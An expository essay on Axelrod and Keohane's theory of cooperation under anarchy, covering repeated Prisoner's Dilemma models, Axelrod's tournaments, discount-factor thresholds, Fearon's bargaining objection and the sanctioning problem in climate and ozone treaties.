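# Cooperation under anarchy: Axelrod and Keohane's argument and international environmental agreements

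## The problem, the games and the 1985 argument

In international relations, the problem of cooperation under anarchy is how states that pursue their own interests, with no government above them, come to keep agreements that each could gain from breaking. In 1985 the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane gave what became one of the standard answers. They argued that states can cooperate on condition that others do, and can build institutions that help this reciprocity work. Economists and political scientists later applied the argument to environmental treaties, although the original essay has no case study on that subject.

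Climate change is the obvious case on which to test the argument. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country emits it, so a state that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. In 2025 emissions rose in 124 countries and fell in 63, according to United Nations Environment Programme figures reported by the Associated Press (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*). Emissions in the 124 countries rose by a total of 189 million tons. The United States accounted for 70% of that increase, because demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. Other governments could protest, bargain or threaten, but neither they nor any world authority could order the United States to burn less coal.

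In this literature, anarchy means the absence of a common government over states, not disorder. Oye pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states under anarchy have produced arms races and trade wars, but also arms control and tariff truces. Since anarchy is present in all these cases, it cannot by itself explain why some end in agreement and others do not.

A stable climate is a public good because nobody can keep a country from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Public goods invite free riding, which is enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten identical countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 4 to itself, and that each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to every one of the ten. A country that cuts alone gets back 1 and ends up 3 behind. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and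 comes out 6 ahead, but a country that leaves the cutting to the other nine comes out 9 ahead. Whatever the others do, a country is 3 worse off if it cuts than if it doesn't. If all ten reason this way, nobody cuts and each ends with zero.

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) defined cooperation more narrowly than everyday usage does, distinguishing it from harmony. In harmony, the policies each government chooses without regard for others already help the others reach their goals. In cooperation, governments whose interests partly conflict adjust their behaviour to the actual or expected preferences of others. Keohane called the result discord if no government even tries to adjust. Governments may adjust through a treaty, but they need not bargain at all, since one state can simply change its policy to spare another some harm. By this definition, a country that closes coal plants because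 solar power has become cheaper is not cooperating. Falling emissions in 63 countries therefore do not prove that those countries cooperated, and some of the hardest empirical work on environmental treaties is distinguishing reductions that result from cooperation from those with other causes.

### Four games

Game theorists describe such situations by how each player ranks the possible outcomes. If two players can each cooperate (C) or defect (D), four outcomes are possible. The usual notation puts a player's own move first, so DC means "I defect while the other cooperates" and CD means the reverse. A player defects by departing from the cooperative course for its own short-term gain, whether or not a treaty forbids it.

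In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD. The name comes from a story about two suspects. The police can convict both on a minor charge, and each suspect can go free by informing on the other, who then gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence; if both keep quiet, a light one. Put two polluting states in place of the suspects and the payoffs might look like this, with state A's payoff first in each cell:

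| | B abates | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A abates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pollutes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by polluting whether B abates (5 against 3) or pollutes (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both pollute and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both abated. The ten-country example above is the same dilemma with more players. In a note to *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) added the technical condition that mutual cooperation must be worth more than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited. The table meets this condition because 3 exceeds 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. Without it, two states might do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating steadily.

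Stag Hunt has the order CC > DC > DD > CD. Hunters surround a stag. If they all hold their places, they all eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. No hunter gains by leaving if the others are sure to stay, but one who suspects that another will leave has good reason to leave first. A government is in this position if it would gladly adopt an expensive environmental standard, provided it could be certain that its neighbours would adopt it too.

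Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, and its preference order is DC > CC > CD > DD. Each driver most wants to keep going while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Two states that share a dying lake are in the same position if each would rather pay for the clean-up alone than lose the lake, but hopes that the other will pay.

In Deadlock, at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the usual symmetric version, both players rank the outcomes DC > DD > CC > CD. An oil exporter that expects to lose more from falling demand than from a warmer climate may be in Deadlock with the rest of the world. Building trust or punishing defection will not help in that case, because the parties have no common interest in cooperating.

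Deciding which game a real situation resembles means judging what governments want, and that judgment is easy to get wrong. Oye relayed the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts used the Prisoner's Dilemma too readily. Wagner thought they should first suspect Deadlock when they see conflict and, when they see apparent cooperation, harmony, in which no one ever had anything to gain from defecting. The game can also change. If clean technology becomes cheap enough, governments gain less from polluting while others abate, and a Prisoner's Dilemma may turn into a Stag Hunt or even harmony.

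### Repetition, discounting and credible threats

The games so far are played only once, but states deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round and can base their moves on what the others did before. A player that defects now may lose the others' cooperation later, and that prospect can outweigh the immediate gain. Repetition also makes the size of the payoffs matter, as well as their order. Raising the reward for cheating from 5 to 50 changes nothing in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where players defect either way, but it makes cooperation much harder to sustain in a repeated one.

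How much later rounds count depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today, the same payoff a year later is worth 2.43, and an endless series of 3s beginning now is worth 3/(1 − δ) = 30. With δ = 0.5, the same series is worth only 6. A government's δ may be lower because it is impatient, as Oye suggested of leaders in their final term, or because it thinks the dealings could end before the later payoffs arrive.

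A well-known objection is that cooperation unravels if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because no later rounds depend on it. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this objection had limited importance for states, since governments seldom know when their dealings will end. Oye was more concerned about the requirement that each round leave the payoffs of later rounds roughly unchanged. A surprise attack fails to meet this requirement because it can change the whole contest at once. Climate change meets it only in part, because carbon dioxide accumulates and each year's emissions alter the problem that states face the next year.

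Repetition improves the prospects for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where a reputation for reliability is useful. In Chicken it can make cooperation less likely, because a driver who expects to meet the same opponent many times has a reason to build a reputation for never swerving.

Later models also rely on the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own plan. Some of these equilibria depend on threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose a state vows to abandon all its pollution controls for good if its neighbour ever cheats, even though doing so would hurt the state more than forgiving the neighbour. As long as the neighbour believes the threat, nobody cheats and the state never has to act on it, so the plans count as an equilibrium. Subgame perfection also requires each player's plan to remain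 its best choice from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach if all goes well. The arrangement fails this test, because a neighbour who looks ahead can see that the state would not carry out its vow. This is the natural standard for treaties without an outside enforcer, since they depend on punishments that the punisher would choose to carry out when the time came.

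### The 1985 essay

Axelrod and Keohane wrote their essay to close a symposium edited by Kenneth Oye, which filled the October 1985 issue of *World Politics* and was also published as a book by Princeton University Press. Each had just published his own book on cooperation, and in the essay they tried to join the two. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* drew on computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a simple rule of reciprocity called Tit for Tat did well. Keohane's *After Hegemony* was about international regimes, which are the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on an issue.

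Axelrod and Keohane had six case studies to draw on, three military and three economic. Robert Jervis wrote on the concerts that great powers form after major wars, Stephen Van Evera on the failure of cooperation in 1914, and George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson on arms races. John Conybeare compared three trade wars, Oye examined monetary diplomacy in the 1930s, and Charles Lipson studied the rescheduling of sovereign debts. Oye called the six a "limited trial" of the theory, which seems about right, since there were few cases and the contributors picked them to suit the framework.

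The contributors shared three dimensions for explaining when cooperation occurs. The first, mutuality of interest, depends on the payoffs, meaning how much the players gain from cooperating together and how strongly they are tempted to defect. Axelrod and Keohane insisted that perceptions define interests, so two governments with the same armies or the same coastline may be playing different games because they understand their situations differently. They called perceptions "always significant and often decisive". Their best evidence was Van Evera's case of European leaders before 1914, who overrated the power of the offensive, the hostility of their neighbours and the value of empire. These beliefs made war look more attractive than it was, and cooperation less attractive. The point applies easily to the environment, where a government's estimate of the damage from pollution may rest on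 contested science.

The shadow of the future is the weight that expected later dealings carry in a present choice. States can sometimes lengthen it by splitting one large exchange into many small ones. In Oye's example, a buyer pays thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, and each side has less to gain from cheating if payments and deliveries alternate in small lots. A long shadow does not guarantee cooperation, however. Conybeare treated the trade wars between England and the Hanseatic towns as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that did not evolve into cooperation between 1300 and 1700. Conybeare blamed the costs of reaching and running agreements, groups that profited from the restrictions, and economic recession.

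The third dimension is the number of actors. Oye argued that cooperation is harder with more players, partly because negotiation becomes harder and partly because the group is more likely to include a government too short-sighted, or too weak at home, to keep its side of a bargain. The most serious problem for pollution control is that punishment can't be limited to the defector. When a defection harms everyone, answering it with another defection harms everyone again, including those who kept their word. Lipson's account of bankers shows that large groups can still cooperate. Rescheduling a country's debt took the consent of hundreds of banks, each tempted to hold out. The big banks cooperated because they dealt with one another daily, and they used their domestic ties to bring the small ones along. States may not have comparable ties.

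Set out premise by premise, in a numbering that Axelrod and Keohane did not use themselves, the argument goes as follows.

1. Each state does better if all cooperate than if all defect, although each is tempted to defect. If the first half is false the states are in Deadlock. If the second half is false they are in harmony and have no problem to solve.
2. The future matters enough to each state for the loss of later cooperation to outweigh what it could gain by defecting now.
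3. States can identify defectors. This takes an agreed standard of what counts as defection as well as the means to observe it. Oye noted that the United States and the European Community could not even agree on whether certain domestic policies amounted to export subsidies.
4. States can aim retaliation at the defector. A tariff can fall on the exports of one country. Extra carbon dioxide cannot fall on one country's climate.
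5. Somebody has enough reason to retaliate. Punishing usually costs the punisher something, while all the cooperators share the benefit of deterrence, so that punishment is itself open to free riding.
6. Where one of these conditions is missing, institutions can supply it, for example by defining violations and circulating information about them.

These premises imply that self-interested states can sustain cooperation with no government above them, but not that they will. Axelrod and Keohane called it a "sanctioning problem" when states struggle to deter defection because they cannot identify defectors, cannot direct retaliation at them, or lack a motive to punish. The argument therefore depends heavily on the sixth premise, but, as Oye acknowledged, setting up and maintaining an institution already takes a great deal of cooperation. States that cannot manage a small bargain may also fail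 to manage the larger one needed to create the institution that would have made the small one possible.

### The life of an environmental treaty

In environmental politics the institution is usually a treaty, which gives governments several occasions to cooperate or defect. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. States then sign. As the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signing a treaty that is subject to ratification expresses a willingness to continue the process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. States consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, for which many governments need the legislature's approval. A state that missed the signing can accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions in its text, typically a minimum number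 of ratifications.

Environmental negotiators often agree first on a framework convention with general aims and later on a protocol with specific obligations. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* uses the ozone treaties as an example. States ratify the two separately, so any state can belong to the convention and attend its meetings but decline the obligations that cost money.

Ratification determines whether a state joins a treaty (participation), but not whether it then does what the treaty requires (compliance). Other members judge compliance largely from reports. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report data every year. Under the Paris Agreement, countries have had to report on their progress since 2024, and UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* describes international procedures for reviewing what they submit. The theory's third premise depends on these reports because a state cannot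 respond to a defection that it has not noticed.

A party can also withdraw from the Paris Agreement by written notice three years or more after the agreement took effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and was out on 27 January 2026, according to the depositary notice, the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025). It has since given notice under the parent treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and will leave it on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice from the United Nations (2026). Neither treaty penalizes withdrawal or requires the other parties' consent. A state that leaves this way breaks no law, but if it then lets its emissions rise while others hold theirs down, it is still defecting in the game's sense.

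Most of the examples in the environmental literature come from three treaties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases down ozone-depleting chemicals in steps, with different timetables for developed and developing countries, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*. It has 198 parties. According to the IISD, a sustainable development research institute, nearly 99% of these chemicals have been phased out.

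The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in force from 2005, set numerical limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 but none for developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew.

The 2015 Paris Agreement, in force since November 2016, aims to hold warming well below 2°C. Each party writes its own emissions pledge and is supposed to replace it with a more ambitious one every five years. The UNFCCC counted 194 parties on 27 January 2026, the day the American withdrawal took effect.

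## How repeated dealing sustains cooperation between two states

The prospect of losing later cooperation can keep a state to its word. The clearest case is two states that face the same Prisoner's Dilemma every year. As in the previous section's table, a state's payoff is 5 if it pollutes while the other abates, 3 if both abate, 1 if both pollute, and 0 if it abates alone.

### Axelrod's tournaments

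In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs for playing it, and received fourteen. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, set out the rules and reprinted the scores. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each meeting lasted 200 rounds and used the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs in the table. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points, not by how many opponents they beat. Two programs that cooperated in every round of a meeting earned 600 points each, and two that defected in every round earned 200 each.

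The winner was Tit for Tat, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points per meeting. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first. Their averages ranged from 472 to 504 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they met each other, and the other programs lost points by provoking retaliation.

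Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 63 programs, including the random one. Entrants had read his analysis of the first. Each game ended at random, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round and escape retaliation. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated at once, forgave as soon as the other player cooperated, and was simple enough for opponents to understand.

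These results made Tit for Tat famous, but they support niceness in general more strongly than that particular program. Two programs that were not nice strongly influenced the order of the top eight. Tit for Tat scored 597 points against one of them, submitted by an entrant named Downing, while the third-place program scored only 158 against it. Rapoport and colleagues reran the first tournament on paper in two stages, splitting the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up won 30%. Nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments.

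They also counted how many opponents each program outscored. Tit for Tat came last, with none, because a player that never defects first and then only copies its partner's previous move can't finish ahead of that partner. This second criticism matters less here, because a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma wants a high payoff for itself and can get one without outscoring its neighbour. A state that cared mainly about staying ahead of its neighbour would be playing a different game.

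### How patient the two states must be

A tournament result depends on who enters, so the stronger support for the argument comes from algebra. Suppose that state B abates until state A pollutes once, and then pollutes for ever. Game theorists call this plan the grim trigger. If A always abates, it receives 3 a year, and with a discount factor δ the whole series is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

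If A pollutes, it receives 5 this year. B pollutes from next year on, so the best A can then do is to pollute too, for 1 a year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

A therefore abates if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so to δ ≥ 1/2. By polluting, A gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year, and the later losses at least offset the gain if A values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The threat is also credible because, once both states are polluting for good, neither gains by abating alone. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

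Tit for Tat is gentler, and A can take advantage of that. If A pollutes once and then abates again, B punishes it for a single year and then returns to cooperation. A receives 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on, when it could have had 3 every year. Only the first two years differ, so A prefers to keep abating if

3 + 3δ ≥ 5 + 0δ,

which gives δ ≥ 2/3. A could also pollute every other year, for 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, but that only repeats the same two-year trade and leads to the same threshold. Polluting for ever again requires δ ≥ 1/2. Since Tit for Tat has to deter all these plans, it works only if δ is at least two thirds.

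With δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 to A. Defecting against the grim trigger is worth 6.5, so A abates, but polluting every other year against Tit for Tat is worth about 7.8, so A cheats.

The calculation shows that neither state would pollute first against a Tit for Tat player, but it leaves open whether that player would want to retaliate if the other state did. Suppose δ = 0.9 and A pollutes once by mistake. If both then follow Tit for Tat, B pollutes the next year while A abates, and they swap roles every year after that. B receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 26. If B overlooked the mistake, both would go straight back to abating, which is worth 30 to B. B would therefore rather not retaliate, so a pair of Tit for Tat players is not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

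Both thresholds look easy to meet if a period lasts one year. A government at δ = 2/3 values next year's payoff a third less than this year's, a far steeper discount than anyone would use to evaluate a dam or a railway. But the relevant period is the time the other state takes to notice a defection and respond, which may be much longer than a year. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, analyzed a continuous-time version with the grim trigger, where a defection goes unanswered for a time Δ and states discount at a rate r. For given payoffs, an agreement holds if the product rΔ is small enough, so doubling the delay harms cooperation as much as doubling the discount rate.

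### Four conditions, applied to pollution

Axelrod and Keohane listed four conditions that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when they change course. They did not apply the list to pollution, but it helps identify which environmental problems suit reciprocity.

States usually have long horizons, since neighbours will share a river or an airshed for as long as both exist, but their leaders have shorter ones. Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the reasons a state may discount the future, but doubts that leaders' personal impatience explains much. Suppose a government would discount at δ = 0.95 if it were sure of staying in office, but has a one in four chance of losing power each year and cares nothing for what happens afterwards. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.75,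 or about 0.71, which just passes the test for Tit for Tat. If its neighbour takes two years to respond, the figure falls to 0.51, which fails the test. Joanne Gowa raised a related objection in a 1986 *International Organization* review of Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, arguing that explaining conflict only through the structure of the international system understates the importance of what happens inside states, and so makes Axelrod's advice look more useful than it is.

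Delayed harm also changes the payoffs themselves. In the ten-country example of the previous section, each country lost 4 by cutting its emissions and gained 10 if all ten did so. If the benefit arrives thirty years later and governments use δ = 0.95 a year, the 10 is worth only about 2.1 today. Each government would then prefer that nobody cut emissions, which puts them in Deadlock. This problem is severe for carbon dioxide but slight for sewage in a shared river, which people downstream notice within days.

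Environmental problems only partly meet the condition of regular stakes. Factories and cars emit roughly similar amounts every year, which suits a strategy of small, repeated responses, but the decisions behind those emissions are less regular. A government that approves a large coal plant commits itself to decades of emissions with a single decision, and its neighbour responds after the money is spent. A timetable of small steps, like the Montreal Protocol's, helps by splitting one large decision into several.

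The arms control cases that Fearon discusses suggest that reliable information can decide whether serious negotiations happen at all. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and the talks of that decade were largely for show, especially on the American side. The two powers agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could easily detect the other's tests. Satellites later allowed each to count the other's missiles, and a treaty limiting them followed in 1972. Pollutants also vary in how easily other states can monitor them. A government can estimate a neighbour's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas the neighbour burns, but methane from livestock and leaking pipes is harder to estimate.

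Feedback on greenhouse gases has been slow. Kyoto's limits applied to a country's total emissions over five years, so other countries could not be sure it had missed its limit until the period ended. If five years count as one round, a government with an annual δ of 0.9 has a δ of 0.59 per round. By the calculation above, permanent retaliation would still deter it from defecting, but Tit for Tat would not.

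### Where reciprocity goes wrong

Axelrod and Keohane recommended reciprocity, but they also saw three ways in which it can work against cooperation.

One problem is that retaliation can provoke more retaliation, as it did after the single mistake in the example above. In the first tournament, a program by Johann Joss copied its opponent like Tit for Tat but occasionally defected without provocation. Rapoport and colleagues' table of scores shows that it earned 230 points against Tit for Tat, which earned 225. Each could have earned 600, but they spent most of the match punishing each other. States are even more prone to this, since each tends to see its own retaliation as fair and the other's as excessive.

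Axelrod's remedy was to return slightly less than one received, or "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". Suppose each state ignores one defection in ten, chosen at random. A single mistake then leads to nine retaliations on average, after which cooperation resumes. But forgiveness also weakens the deterrent. A state that pollutes once now has a nine-tenths chance of losing 3 next year, so the condition becomes 2.7δ ≥ 2 and the required δ rises from 0.67 to about 0.74. How much to forgive therefore depends on how common mistakes are, and states that can observe one another well can be strict.

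A second problem is that reciprocity gives governments a reason to withhold concessions until they can trade them. A state that can exchange a tariff cut for something it wants would be foolish to make the cut for nothing, even when it would benefit the state's own consumers. Arthur Dunkel, who headed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), said in a 1984 lecture that Keohane cites in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) that "it may pay to postpone one's liberalization" if doing so can bring others to liberalise sooner. Similarly, a government that expects negotiations on pollution in five years may keep an old power station open so that it can offer to close it, or so that any percentage cut it accepts will start from a higher baseline.

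Finally, a new bargain can undo an earlier one. Suppose A lowers its tariff on B's wheat in return for access to B's market, and then gives C an even lower tariff. B has opened its market in return for an advantage that no longer exists. Trade negotiators deal with this through the unconditional most-favoured-nation clause, by which each state promises its partners any better terms it later gives to another state. The clause protects old bargains but weakens reciprocity, because C may receive benefits from A's deals without offering much in return.

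Pollution agreements are less prone to this last problem. If A cuts its carbon emissions under an agreement with B, a later agreement with C doesn't reduce B's benefit. The problem instead is that C benefits from the first agreement without contributing, whether or not A wants it to.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Tit for Tat assumes that the two states know what counts as a fair return. Keohane took up this assumption in *Reciprocity in international relations*, which distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equivalent value, as when two governments trade one tariff cut for another. Under diffuse reciprocity, equivalence is looser and the partner may be a group. A state does its share without expecting any one member to repay it, because it believes the group as a whole will treat it well over time.

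Keohane adapted the distinction from the sociologist Peter Blau. Blau had separated economic exchange, in which the parties specify what each will give and need no trust, from social exchange, in which obligations are vaguer and extend over time. In diffuse reciprocity, a state's cooperation depends more on whether the group continues to function than on what any particular member did last year, so shared norms of obligation become more important. Keohane insisted that this need not involve altruism, because even a self-interested state can accept a standard of behaviour if it expects to benefit from the arrangement the standard supports.

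Specific reciprocity makes cheating easy to recognise and answer, but it invites the echoing feuds described above and can demand a response that a government will not give. One of Keohane's examples was the 1985 hijacking of an American airliner by Shiite militants, to which the United States could not have replied in kind without seizing innocent hostages of its own. Similarly, a government whose neighbour poisons a shared lake is unlikely to poison it further in retaliation. Diffuse reciprocity avoids exact retaliation, but a state that does a little less than its share each year may never do anything that obviously calls for a response.

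Most environmental cooperation combines specific and diffuse reciprocity. Two countries on a river can specify who will build which treatment plant and check that it works. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, governments have not agreed how many tons of Indian abatement would be a fair return for a ton of German abatement. Keohane concluded that neither form of reciprocity was a perfect formula, and pointed to international trade, where governments had developed rules that captured some of the benefits of both.

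### The folk theorem

The derivation above shows that patient states can cooperate, not that they will. However much the two states care about the future, it is also an equilibrium for both to pollute in every period regardless of what the other does, because neither gains by abating alone.

Many other outcomes are possible between these extremes, and the folk theorem describes their range. It got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published a proof. Each state in the table can guarantee itself 1 a year by polluting. According to the theorem, if the states are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each state more than 1 a year can be sustained by some equilibrium.

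Repeated dealing can sustain some very unequal outcomes. Suppose B abates every year, while A abates in only two years out of five and pollutes in the other three. Over five years A receives 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5, an average of 4.2, and B receives 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0, an average of 1.2. B still does slightly better than the 1 it would get each year if cooperation collapsed. If A threatens to pollute for ever whenever B departs from the pattern, B will keep abating, provided it is patient enough.

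Mutual abatement, exploitation and permanent pollution can all be equilibria between the same two patient states, so observing any one of them neither confirms nor refutes the theory. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to explain what states do. The theory is easier to test on impatient states. With the grim trigger, steady mutual abatement is impossible below δ = 1/2, and researchers can look for less cooperation where governments are unstable or violations are hard to detect. Above that threshold, something else has to explain which equilibrium the states reach. Axelrod and Keohane study perceptions and institutions partly to supply that explanation.

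### Fearon's objection

States that can enforce many agreements must first choose one, and they will rarely rank the options the same way. In the example above, A would hold out for its 4.2 and B for equal treatment. Fearon argued that the literature had confused this bargaining problem with the problem of enforcement. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model of whether states will keep an agreement, but it leaves out how they choose its terms.

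Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states can adopt either of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. Once one concedes, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. In this second phase, if either state defects, the other retaliates permanently.

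Let state 1 receive x a year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, while state 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each loses per year without an agreement. If neither gives in immediately, the expected time until they agree is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

A long shadow of the future means a low discount rate r. The expected delay before agreement is inversely proportional to r, so halving r doubles the delay. States hold out longer because the better deal pays off over a longer effective future, while they lose relatively little by waiting another year for it. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and states discount by 10% a year. They then have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, even in the equilibrium with the longest delays. The same formula gives a 39% chance at a discount rate of 5%.

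The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals exist. Real negotiators can split the difference, and in standard bargaining models, parties that know each other's interests and can make any offer agree at once. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs an agreement, because holding out can then show that a side can manage without one. However, Fearon acknowledged that such models have many equilibria and that only some show longer delays among more patient states. With more than two parties, a state that holds out also risks the others settling without it, which should make it more accommodating.

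Fearon's evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Settlements of borders and civil wars, which the parties expect to last, often come after long stalemates, while governments agree fairly quickly on short-lived tasks such as joint intervention in currency markets. But border disputes and currency crises differ in many ways besides how long a settlement will last, and Fearon presented the comparison as rough. He placed environmental treaties somewhere between these extremes and offered no firm generalisation about them.

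Case studies can also lead researchers to underestimate how often the fear of cheating keeps negotiations from starting. States that expect any agreement to fail for lack of enforcement have little reason to negotiate seriously, so researchers who study serious negotiations will find governments arguing about terms and seldom about cheating.

Fearon's model keeps the 1985 argument's condition for enforcement, that no agreement survives unless the future matters enough. But the objection undermines the further inference that a longer shadow of the future makes cooperation more likely. A longer shadow makes an agreement easier to keep but may make it harder to reach, and the balance between the two effects depends on the case. Axelrod and Keohane's advice to lengthen the shadow therefore has a drawback they did not account for, because governments have more reason to fight at the start over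 the rules of an institution they expect to last for decades.

Climate change looks like a hard case on this view. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer when the yearly loss from having no agreement is small compared with the difference between the deals. The harm from this year's emissions arrives mostly in later decades, while deciding who must cut, and by how much, involves large sums now. The state that loses least from delay also has the most bargaining power. A large fossil-fuel exporter can wait longer than a low-lying island, which would accept almost any agreement that slowed the warming.

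## Punishment when many states pollute

When states share an atmosphere, retaliation also hurts those that kept their word. In the earlier example of ten countries, a cut costs the country making it 4 and brings 1 to each of the ten. Suppose one country fails to make its cut, and a second gives up its own in retaliation. The second country's retaliation takes 1 from the defector, but also 1 from each of the eight countries that kept their word. The retaliator loses 1 too, but saves the 4 its cut was costing.

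### The sanctioning problem in a shared atmosphere

Greenhouse gases raise all three difficulties in Axelrod and Keohane's sanctioning problem: identifying defectors, aiming retaliation and finding a motive to punish.

Noticing that somebody has defected is easier than finding out who. A monitoring station can measure the carbon dioxide in the air but can't identify who emitted it, so governments rely on national reports, which come late. Fujita and Takashima (2016) point out in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* that, under the Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules, nobody could detect a violation until two or three years after the five-year commitment period had ended. A government that exceeded its limit from the first year therefore had seven or eight years before the others could respond.

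Retaliation is even more poorly targeted than the small example suggests, because the share of innocent countries it harms grows with the number of countries. When one of ten countries retaliates against a single defector, eight of the nine countries that suffer are innocent, and with 190 countries, 188 of 189 are.

A state that imposes a tariff or a blockade usually loses by it, but one that retaliates by polluting saves money. In the example it saves 4 and loses 1, so it would have preferred to pollute all along. The nine loyal countries become reluctant to retaliate when they consider what they would lose together. If all nine give up their cuts, each one's payoff falls to zero, from 6 a year when all ten cut.

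One punishment that seems to avoid all three difficulties is for every state to return to business as usual after any defection. As Harstad (2024) notes in *On International Cooperation*, states can use it without knowing who polluted, because it treats them all alike. They also don't have to target the defector, and no single government has to act against its own interest. Many economists who study self-enforcing treaties have assumed this punishment for these reasons.

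### How much abatement the threat can support

Harstad's abatement game shows what this threat could achieve if states believed it. Each of m states chooses an amount of abatement x every year, counted from business as usual. Abating x costs a state bx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, and every unit that another state abates is worth c to it. A state's yearly payoff is therefore

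c × (the total abatement of the others) − bx²/2.

The benefit a state gets from its own abatement does not appear in the formula. At business as usual, a state has already cut emissions to the point where the cost of cutting one more ton equals its own benefit from that cut. Beyond that point, its own benefit offsets part of the cost, leaving a net cost of bx²/2.

If all m states abate x, each receives c(m − 1)x − bx²/2 a year. A state that defects does best to abate nothing. It then enjoys the others' abatement for one year, worth c(m − 1)x, and gets zero in every later year because cooperation has ended. It complies if

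[c(m − 1)x − bx²/2] / (1 − δ) ≥ c(m − 1)x.

Multiplying by 1 − δ and cancelling gives δc(m − 1)x ≥ bx²/2, and hence

x ≤ 2δc(m − 1)/b.

If every state abates one more unit, each gains c(m − 1) from the others' units and pays about bx for its own. The best abatement level for the group is therefore x = c(m − 1)/b, where the gain equals the cost. Substituting this level into the compliance condition gives δ ≥ 1/2.

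With m = 10 and b = c = 1, the best abatement is 9 units, which gives each state 81 − 40.5 = 40.5 a year. A defector saves 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 every year, which is why the threshold is one half. If δ is 0.3, the states can sustain at most 2 × 0.3 × 9 = 5.4 units, which gives each about 34 a year. They get 84% of the best payoff from 60% of the best abatement because the last units are the most expensive.

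Since δ covers the whole time the other states take to respond, a government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 has a δ of about 0.3 when the response takes eleven or twelve years. With Kyoto's delay of eight years, δ is 0.43, a little below the threshold, and the ten states could sustain about 7.7 units. Slow reporting alone would not have done much damage, provided that governments expected a violation to end cooperation for good.

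Harstad also relaxes two assumptions, that the others always notice a defection and that punishment lasts for ever. Suppose they notice with probability q and suspend cooperation for T years. The condition, slightly rearranged, is that the cost a defector saves must not exceed its expected loss:

bx²/2 ≤ q(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × [c(m − 1)x − bx²/2].

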